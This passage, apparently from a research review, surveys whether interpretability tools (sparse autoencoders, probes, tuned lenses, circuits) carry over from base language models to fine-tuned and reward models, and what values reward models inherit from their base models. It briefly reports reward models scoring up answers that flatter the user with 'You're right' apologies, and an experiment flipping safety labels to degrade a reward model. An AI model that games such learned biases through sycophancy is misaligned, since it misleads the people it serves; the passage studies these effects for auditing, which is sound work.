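For Mistral, the two SAEs seem interchangeable in the first column, partly because the comparison is with zeroing the residual stream, a drastic change that Kissane and colleagues called very unrealistic. The base SAE does worse in the second column, leaving 39.1 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 30.8 per cent for the chat SAE. For Qwen, the base SAE explains 17 percentage points less of the variance than the chat SAE but recovers more of the loss.

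So an SAE can miss much of an activation without much harm to next-token prediction. This is reassuring for someone studying a chat model, but worrying for someone studying a reward model. Loss recovered measures only what the later layers and the token head use to predict text. A reward model's later layers and head are trained to produce a score instead, and they may use some of what the SAE leaves out. For example, a chat model might not need precise information about how polite the answer has been to choose its next word, but a reward model might need it to score the answer.

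The table also excludes the less than 1 per cent of activations with extremely large norms, which SAEs trained on one model could not reconstruct in the other. Including them lowered the variance that the base SAE explained in Mistral's chat model from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent. Nearly all of Mistral's outliers were on newlines or the marker that opens a text, which a researcher studying a language model can filter out. Kissane and colleagues did not report on the end-of-sequence token, from which many reward models take their score, so that token is the first place to check before reusing an SAE.

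The failure on Gemma is much more serious. Negative variance explained means the reconstruction was further from the activation than a constant guess would have been. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat versions. Yang and colleagues built their small reward models on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, apparently the same one. If so, SAEs trained on the pretrained Gemma would have failed on that model even before any reward training.

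Kissane and colleagues repaired the milder drift in Mistral by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, whereas training from scratch had taken 800 million. With outliers included, the repaired SAE explained 65.4 per cent of the variance, against 69.4 per cent for the chat SAE. If the same ratio of training tokens held for reward models, the 8 to 24 hours that Nadaf measured for training an SAE on one layer would fall to less than ten minutes. But Kissane and colleagues did not try to repair the Gemma SAE or check whether the repaired features were as easy to interpret.

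Comparing the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version may help predict whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model will work on the fine-tuned one. The 2024 follow-up project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compared these activations on the same text before testing any SAE. For a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, the average cosine similarity was 0.96, and the base SAE explained 58 per cent of the variance, down from 68 per cent on the base model. For a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on instructions and then on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the base SAE failed. Two models are too few to set a similarity threshold, but the comparison needs no labels, training or token head, so researchers can run it on a reward model without modifying it.

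### Old features in new contexts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They also separated the effects of new text and new weights. When they ran the base models on chat transcripts instead of general text, the share of variance that the base SAEs left unexplained rose by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat models' activations on the same transcripts added only 2 to 3 per cent.

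More than half of the deterioration therefore came from the text. Reward models take prompts with responses as input, so an SAE trained on general text would perform worse on them even if reward training left the backbone unchanged. Kissane and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested Mistral's SAEs on answers from its chat model. The variance explained fell to 54.4 per cent for the chat SAE and 49.7 per cent for the base SAE.

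Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the same features are active in both models. Galichin and colleagues examined the roughly 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most. On these tokens, only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either model were active in both. The base SAEs could still reconstruct these chat activations fairly well, so Galichin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate. Their experiments on refusal support this, because base SAE features that had become active on harmful instructions in the chat model controlled whether it refused.

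An SAE's dictionary may therefore still work in a reward model while its labels are no longer accurate, and neither score in the table above would show this.

Other researchers have reported features that exist only after fine-tuning. They often use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models and gives each entry a separate direction in each model. If an entry's direction in the base model shrinks to almost nothing, they count the feature as new. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), most features that look new under the usual sparsity penalty are artefacts. The penalty can erase the base model's direction for a concept even when the base model represents it. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its reward model could exaggerate the number of new features in the same way.

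### Probes and lenses

A probe needs less of the backbone to stay the same than an SAE does, because it reads one direction, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation vector. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model fine-tuned on reasoning that a stronger model had written. In the successors, the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

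Fine-tuning hardly worsened the probes' performance. Tsatsos measured their AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. It changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompts from the set used for training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

Geometry explains some of this tolerance. When a direction turns by an angle θ, its component along the old probe shrinks to cos θ of its length, which for 30 degrees is still 0.87. AUC depends only on the order of the prompts, so uniform shrinkage does not lower it. This applies less to an SAE, because an SAE also has to reconstruct the component at right angles to the old direction, which a probe can ignore. For a 30-degree turn, that component is half the direction's length (sin 30° = 0.5).

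It is less clear what the probes detected. On the independent set, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of requests that sounded harmful but were benign, so they relied partly on alarming wording. Representations of wording may survive fine-tuning more easily than those of the subtler properties that an auditor of a reward model cares about, such as whether an answer is honest.

Tsatsos excluded models trained by reinforcement learning because the activations of the available ones were almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. These results don't show that a reward model's activations would change as little, because the two models trained in RLHF start differently. The policy starts with a token head that already fits its backbone, while a reward model usually starts with a random head.

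In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether a tuned lens trained on one model works on a fine-tuned version of it. The tuned lens refines the logit lens. Before applying the token head, it passes each layer's residual stream through a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that translates it into the form the token head was trained on. They applied the maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on it, and used Vicuna's own token head. On general text, the gap between the lens's predictions and Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte larger than with maps trained on Vicuna. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless conversations, which developers often use to train reward models, they found no significant difference between the two sets of maps.

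A researcher could try the same maps on a reward model with $w_r$ in place of the token head. But Belrose and colleagues trained the maps only to reproduce token probabilities, so the maps may not preserve information that the token head ignores.

### Carrying tools across with a map

If fine-tuning has rotated the activation space, a researcher can fit a map between the two models to undo the rotation. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used general web text to fit affine maps between models of different sizes within a family. Probes transferred from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to a 160-million-parameter one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. Transferred SAEs needed further training, but this took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch.

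The SAEs performed poorly partly because the models had different widths. An SAE from a narrow model can write to only as many dimensions as that model has. A base model and its reward model have the same width, so this problem would not arise.

Chen and colleagues also examined two GPT-2 Small features that have large components in directions that barely affect the token head's output. These "entropy features" kept that property when transferred to a larger model. Language models evidently use such directions, and a reward head's output could depend on them.

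Maps between models can fail badly. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) trace many of these failures to the data used to fit the maps. They transferred refusal directions between pairs of chat models. When the map was fitted to ordinary questions, a transferred direction had on average 54 per cent of the effect of the target model's own direction. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels, to the map's data, the figure rose to 102 per cent. Random directions had at most 1 per cent of the effect.

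They explain this with a coverage score. Let $\delta$ be the direction to carry, $X$ the source model's activations on the map's training data (with the mean subtracted), and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty that keeps the map's weights small. Then

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X.$$

$S_\lambda$ multiplies the part of $\delta$ along each principal direction of the data by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the data's total squared variation along that direction. This factor is close to 1 if the data vary a lot along the direction. If they don't vary at all, the factor is 0 and the map loses that part of the tool.

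One of their results bears directly on reward models. The map's general data included 600 questions from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but a direction for picking out correct answers recovered only 16 per cent of its benefit on ARC. The direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the general data had the ARC questions without their answers. Adding unlabelled questions with answers raised recovery to 88 per cent. A researcher mapping a base model onto its reward model would therefore want prompts with responses, including bad ones.

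Armstrong and colleagues also transferred tools from base models to instruction-tuned models and vice versa. With suitable data, sentiment probes and directions for truthful answers recovered 93 to 101 per cent, while the ARC direction recovered 61 to 92 per cent.

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), flexible maps fitted the activations better than rigid rotations did, but probes transferred less well through them. The paper recommends retraining the probe if the original labelled texts are available, since this requires few resources.

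### Do circuits survive?

An interpretability tool can keep working after fine-tuning even though the model's computation has changed. Researchers check whether an explanation still holds by comparing circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a particular task.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. With all other attention heads disabled, a set of 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66 per cent. The same 72 heads reached 65 per cent in Vicuna, where the full model scored 67. In two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, they reached 73 and 72 per cent, but both full models scored 82. A new search of the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that included all or nearly all of the original 72, so the original explanation was still correct for these models but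 incomplete.

Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used mathematical tasks on which the models did badly before fine-tuning, and found that the connections in the circuit changed more than they had for the box task. Most components stayed in the circuit, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did.

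Preference prediction is probably closer to Wang and colleagues' case, because freezing the backbone made Yang and colleagues' reward models less accurate on the kind of comparisons they were trained on.

The amount of change also varies widely between models. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compares the 300 most important connections behind "us versus them" bias before and after fine-tuning on Shakespeare. For statements about the in-group, GPT-2 Small kept 92 per cent of these connections and Llama-2 kept 2 per cent. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies how a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. It reports that base and instruction-tuned versions shared many of their most important connections, but in a different order of importance. Given this variation, a researcher can't assume that a circuit survived fine-tuning without looking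 for it again.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the form of fine-tuning most like reward training. It trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model, using the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues studied, but the model keeps its token head. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO bypassed an ability learned in pretraining without removing it. A probe might therefore detect the bypassed ability even when intervening on it does not change the model's output.

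### When the head changes too

A chat model still has to predict tokens, so its training encourages it to preserve whatever the token head uses. Ordinary reward models don't have this constraint, and neither does the AI text detector that Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced the token head of Gemma 2 2B with a two-output classification head and fine-tuned the network to tell human writing from AI writing. They then adapted Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs separately to the detector and to the original base model, using the same documents for both.

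| Layer | Active features, base | Active features, detector | Variance unexplained, base (%) | Variance unexplained, detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48.7 | 40.2 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 67.8 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 66.6 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 3.8 |
| 22 | 74.0 | 7.2 | 13.8 | 5.2 |

The base model's SAEs used more features in the later layers than at layer 7, while the detector's SAEs used progressively fewer, down to about seven per activation. One plausible explanation is that a network that only has to output a single judgement drops much of the information needed to predict the next word. If reward models do the same, many features in a base model's SAE could be inactive in the reward model's upper layers, where attribution and the logit lens are most informative.

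Dugan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the SAE features. On documents like the training data, the detector's features gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 97.5, against 92.6 for the base model's. On the least familiar of the COLING test sets, the base model's features did better, scoring 92.2 against 76.1, even though the base SAEs reconstructed their activations less accurately. Features from the unmodified Gemma Scope SAEs scored 88.9 on that set.

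Dugan and colleagues ran the base SAEs only on the base model's activations, never on the detector's, so this result does not show that the SAEs transfer. It is better evidence that fine-tuning can harm generalisation. The base model already had features that separated the two kinds of writing, and the fine-tuned features generalised less well, much as Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion would predict.

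A text detector also differs from a reward model in its training loss. Each document has its own label, so training fixes what each output means, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the difference between two responses' scores. The drop in the detector's active features could come from the new head, the yes-or-no labels or the narrow task, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Results from DPO models don't identify the cause either, because those models keep the token head.

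The measurements would also need to change, because loss recovered is undefined for a network that predicts no tokens. A researcher could put an SAE's reconstruction into the reward model and count how often the same response still scores higher, or measure how much the gap between the two scores changes. To separate the effect of the head from that of the loss, they could train a DPO model and an ordinary reward model from the same base on the same comparisons, then run one base SAE on both. Razin and colleagues trained such matched pairs, but used them to compare how well the two designs generalise.

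## Behavioural experiments on what reward models keep from their base models

Researchers can also compare reward models' scores to look for what they inherited from their base models, without using SAEs or probes to examine their internals. If two reward models were trained on the same preference comparisons but started from different language models, a consistent difference in which responses they score higher probably comes from the base models.

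### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave a reward model every token in its vocabulary as the answer, one at a time, and sorted the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 runs for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. The result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought of trying. Because all the answers share one prompt, the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free for each prompt doesn't affect the ranking.

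They ran the search on ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Three of the ten are Yang and colleagues' Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs). The two smallest GRMs, a 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama, were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to "LOVE", "felicity" and "love", while the Llama model scored "freedom" highest. The lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama model.

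They measured agreement between two models with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They found that models with the same base agreed more. In a follow-up paper, Christian and colleagues reported that this effect accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in token-rank differences between reward models.

The 27 per cent figure is for base model alone and probably overstates its effect. When Christian and colleagues also accounted for how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69, compared with only 0.05 for a shared base. The two predictors overlap heavily in this sample. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, whereas all the Llama models have 8 billion or fewer and ranked between 10th and 20th. Ten models are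 too few to separate the effect of base model from the effects of size and quality.

In the same paper, common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was significant in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing and in seven when it asked for the "worst". With an adjustment for how positive each word is, it was significant in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect may come from the base models, which were trained to predict common words. That is plausible, but people may also prefer familiar words to obscure ones, in which case the reward models could have learned the effect from the preference data.

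### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested the impression that one model gives high scores to "love" and another to "freedom" by measuring how the models rank words for two broad kinds of value. They took the words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". They scored these words on the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied phrasings. For each model and prompt, they took the median rank of the words in each category. Using ranks also removes the large differences in scale between models, whose average scores on the original prompt ran from about −30 to 17.

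On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher-ranking group would beat one from the other about 61 per cent of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy is trained to find high scores. In the top ten, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

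The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, where Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to what the worst thing is. This is good evidence that the effect concerns value, because a model that scored "freedom" highly whatever the question would have shown the same pattern on both sets of prompts. A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. Only care reversed on the negative prompts. Authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the differences on those three themes may have more to do with the words than with what the models treat as good.

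Christian and colleagues then gave the prompts to the instruction-tuned language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 82 nouns by the log probability each model assigned them as the next token, and found the same split, including the reversal. The base versions, before instruction tuning, also showed the split, so it originates in pretraining.

What a reward model scores highly only partly matches what its base model would say. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues noted that "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for some pretrained Gemma models but not for any of the reward models. Either instruction tuning or preference training must have removed those preferences but not the one for communion.

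### Treating two language models as a reward model

The log probabilities of two language models can be combined into a reward. In RLHF, training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_1$. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi_2(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

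$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x), \qquad c(x) = \beta\log Z(x).$$

This is the implicit reward. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, $\pi_2$ had been trained from $\pi_1$. The algebra doesn't require this relation, and Christian and colleagues applied it to two models without it, using Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$. Fine-tuning Gemma on the resulting reward would turn Gemma into Llama. They could then search this reward token by token, as with any other reward model.

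The raw log ratio gives poor results because it can rank tokens highly that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a scrap of code has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under Gemma and $10^{-9}$ under Llama, while "Freedom" has 0.2 and 0.6. The log ratios are 6.9 for the code and 1.1 for "Freedom", so the code ranks higher. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the code's score to about 0.000000003 and that of "Freedom" to 0.44. They checked the measure by fine-tuning Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those words were the top ten tokens when they compared the altered Gemma with the original.

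In a comparison of the ordinary Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 tokens the models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a Markdown formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. These 21 comparisons used a single prompt.

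The weighted score mostly measures which words the two models would generate, so it refines the log-probability result more than it adds independent support. It also can't show that a reward model built on either one keeps the difference. Razin and colleagues showed that a model can score answers well even when it can't generate them. They trained an implicit reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model picked the correct route in 99.3 per cent of test pairs but generated no correct routes itself.

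### Training on identical data

The ten public reward models differ in size, data and training method as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models in pairs, one from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and one from Gemma 2 2B Instruct. Both models in each pair used the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and settings: two passes through the data, 16 comparisons per step, and rank-32 LoRA. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps and ran exhaustive token search on each snapshot.

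On the Skywork dataset, with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the first snapshot. It narrowed over the next few snapshots and levelled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. The two models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one scoring "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower than before, and the Llama-based one raising "families" and lowering "accuracy". Training was still changing token rankings after the gap levelled off. At step 4,000 of 9,578, Kendall's τ between the Llama-based model's current and final rankings was about 0.75, so roughly one token pair in eight had yet to switch to its final order.

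A head with random weights has no systematic preference for freedom over love. The models had already processed 16,000 comparisons by the first snapshot, so training produced the early gap by connecting a new head to a pretrained backbone. The preference can fairly be called "inherited", but it wasn't present in the reward model before training.

To test whether more data would remove the gap, they trained further pairs on subsets of another dataset, Unified Feedback.

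| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Agency/communion gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely mitigated |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, as GRMs | More than 630,000 | Large |

Llama and Gemma needed around 100,000 comparisons, but this isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and on the Skywork data its gap seemed, if anything, to widen during training. The GRMs kept a large gap after six times as much data, perhaps because their training includes an extra loss that preserves the base model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues offer that explanation but didn't test it. A test would require training a pair of ordinary reward models on the same 630,000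 comparisons.

The data experiment also changes the number of comparisons and the number of updates together. With two passes and 16 comparisons per step, 13,000 comparisons give about 1,600 updates and 106,000 give about 13,000. The early plateau on Skywork suggests that new comparisons help and that further updates on the same data do little, but nobody has varied the two separately. The results also cover only one finished model for each base and dataset, so it's hard to say how much a different random head would have changed them.

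Work on policies supports the general pattern. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models using two preference datasets and two algorithms. They estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative or kind when, for example, telling someone what their cake tasted like. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The choice of dataset affected the weights, but most of them did not converge between the two model families. These models kept their token heads, so the base model's lasting influence isn't limited to networks with a reward head.

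Reward models keep abilities as well as values from their base models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same data. Replacing the usual Llama 3 base with the best model of similar size improved RewardBench performance by 3 to 14 per cent. Two of the base models shared the same pretraining. The reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B got 64.7 per cent of the safety comparisons right, while the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version got 84.6 per cent right. Preference training evidently made use of something about safety that the base model had learned during instruction tuning.

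### What one-word answers and low-rank training leave open

Reward models are trained on whole responses, so a one-word answer such as "freedom" is an unusual input for them. Under Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion, fine-tuning changes a network's features least on inputs unlike its training data. If that holds here, the base model's influence should be strongest on one-word answers, and the gap between Gemma and Llama could be smaller on ordinary responses. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues also looked for longer high-scoring answers, using a search algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. They found strings with themes like those of the one-word results, including an ungrammatical message about "authentic Love". But they ran that search only on the small Gemma-based model, so it doesn't show whether the gap persists in full sentences.

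LoRA may also have made the gap more durable than full training would have. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA preserved more of a base model's performance outside the task being trained than full fine-tuning, which made weight changes of 10 to 100 times higher rank. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when BERT, an older text-classification model, learned new tasks, its performance on earlier ones fell by 19.9 percentage points with full training and 0.6 with LoRA. However, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found substantial forgetting with plain LoRA. The figure of 100,000 comparisons comes from training with LoRA at one rank and one learning rate, and full training might need fewer.

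Even if the gap survived both changes, an interpretability researcher wouldn't know where in the model to look for its source. The developer discards the token head, so the preference must reach an ordinary reward model through the backbone. That fits Riggs and Brinkmann's idea that preference training reuses features from pretraining. But Llama gives "Freedom" a high probability from its state at the end of the prompt, before the word has appeared, while the reward model computes its score after processing the word.

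At least two mechanisms could explain how a reward model inherits values from its base model. The reward model might represent freedom as something good and score that directly, or attention might carry forward what the backbone expected to come next, so that the score rises when the answer matches. In the second case, the score would partly measure how predictable an answer is, which would also explain the bonus for common words. Both mechanisms predict the same rankings but would call for different repairs. Christian and colleagues leave the question open, writing that "mechanistic interpretability tools are needed" to show how the values are inherited.

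## Sparse autoencoders trained on reward models

Scores alone can't show how a reward model arrives at a preference, so some researchers have trained SAEs on reward models' activations. Training them poses no problem, but it's less clear whether their features explain the score or reveal anything that a careful reader of scored examples would miss. Other projects start from existing language model SAEs instead. *SteerRM* (2026) uses features from these SAEs to reduce formatting bias in finished reward models, while *SparseRM* (2025) and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* use them to build new reward models.

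### Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model

The preference model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* had about seven billion parameters. It was built on GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (HH) comparisons. Brinkmann trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. Each SAE had 32,000 features and was trained on about 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations.

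To find the features that mattered most, Riggs and Brinkmann scored nearly all of the roughly 160,000 HH comparisons and kept the 2,000 with the largest gap between the two responses. Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have taken too many runs, so they first estimated the effects with attribution patching. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, removing it changes the residual stream $h$ by $-f_i d_i$, and the score changes by approximately

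$$\Delta r \approx -f_i\, d_i^\top \nabla_h r.$$

The gradient $\nabla_h r$ is the same for every feature, so one backward pass covers the whole dictionary. They averaged it over four steps to make the estimate more accurate. Because the gradient passes through all the later layers, the estimate includes indirect effects, unlike the product $w_r^\top d_i$ that Nadaf recommends. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time, and measured the actual change in score. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to test every feature.

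One of these features was active on "I don't know". In one pair, removing it raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the rejected response's score, because the feature wasn't active on that response. Features for parts of web addresses and for repeated text also lowered the score, while features for thanks and for apologetic phrases such as "You're right" raised it. Riggs and Brinkmann tested these interpretations by writing new responses. An answer made of fake web addresses scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris, and a statement that the assistant was wrong and the user was right could raise a response's score a lot.

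However, removing the features rarely closed the whole gap. Answers with web addresses still scored lower after the five most important features were removed. Removing three apology features lowered the inflated scores, but not to the level of the plain answer. Removing four features for thanks returned the score to that of the original answer in only two of the phrasings tested. All later computation depends on the residual stream at the layer of the intervention, so the rest of the effect must lie in other features at that layer or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some of the gap may also be unrelated to the bias, since the edited answers differed in other ways, such as punctuation.

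The SAEs for later layers had less interpretable features and reconstructed activations less accurately for a given number of active features. At layer 20, the unexplained variance was very high. Riggs suggested that late activations, especially in a reward model, might not be sums of a few features. If so, SAEs would be least reliable near the output, where attribution is most direct. But the study included no SAEs trained on GPT-J itself, so these problems could equally come from the base model or the training settings.

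### Would reading the examples have been enough?

A commenter on the post asked whether the SAEs had beaten a simpler method. A researcher could compare high-scoring and low-scoring responses, notice that the high-scoring ones contain "thank you" more often, and add "thank you" to an answer to see if the score rises. The commenter said that labs already do this and have found strong biases, including one towards longer answers.

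Riggs replied that SAE features could do better because they suggest hypotheses and isolate effects. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also delete the final full stop, which the model rewards separately. A list of features that affect the score could show them that they had changed two things. This is a good argument, but he and Brinkmann hadn't compared the methods. He also had low expectations for using his current set-up to search a large dataset for biases without a hypothesis.

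Another commenter used a text search on the HH training data and found that "https://" appeared only in the preferred response in 199 comparisons and only in the rejected one in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. Both results match the direction of the SAE features, so the model probably learned from the preference data to give both phrases lower scores. Riggs and Brinkmann's idea that the features come from pretraining could still be right, because GPT-J could already have had a feature for web addresses that preference training connected to a lower score.

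A third commenter found the features very superficial and asked whether preference learning was really so crude. Riggs blamed the small, old model and the inconsistent HH data, and said he would be very surprised to find the same problems in the model behind ChatGPT.

### Choosing training data with SAE features

*SAFER* used better reward models and more specific tests. The researchers trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on the residual stream three-quarters of the way through each reward model. They trained it first on 100 million tokens of general web text, then on only the last token of each sentence in the safety data, because they expected safety to be expressed across a sentence more than in any single word.

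To pick out safety features, they added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read the contexts in which the top features were active and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with a rating of 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80 per cent of the time.

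These ratings cover what a feature is about, which may have little to do with how it affects the score. The top-ranked feature has $s = 0.59$, so it is more active in chosen responses, but GPT-4o described it as marking harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. Perhaps it is active when a refusal mentions the content being refused.

For the main test, the researchers scored each response by how active the safe features were relative to the unsafe ones, then ranked the comparisons by how far the chosen response's score exceeded the rejected one's. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the top-ranked comparisons, trained a new reward model on the altered data and measured its accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. The 1B model trained on unaltered data scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

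| Basis for choosing pairs to swap | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Chat, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reward model's score gap | 89.9 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 92.3 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| SAE trained on general text only | 91.1 | 89.1 | 73.8 | 88.0 |
| Full SAE method | 83.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

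With the full method, swapping about 500 pairs lowered the safety score by nine points and barely changed the chat score. No other method in the table was as selective at that rate. The SAE trained on the same reward model's activations, but only on general text, needed many more swaps to produce a similar drop. As in Galichin and colleagues' tests on chat transcripts, the kind of text used for training mattered even when the activations came from the network being studied.

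The researchers also tried to improve the reward models by deleting the lowest-ranked pairs. At best, this raised safety scores from 92.3 to 94.2 in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the 3B model. The method beat random deletion at every deletion rate they tried, but the gains are small. In the 1B model, random deletion gave safety scores ranging from 91.2 to 93.0.

Neither test intervenes on the reward model that the SAE was trained on. Like a successful probe, the tests show that the features carry information about safety, but not that the reward model used it. They do suggest that SAEs can be useful on late layers. At the 5 per cent rate, the ranking from the 1B model's last layer reduced safety the most of the four layers tested, to 63.4.

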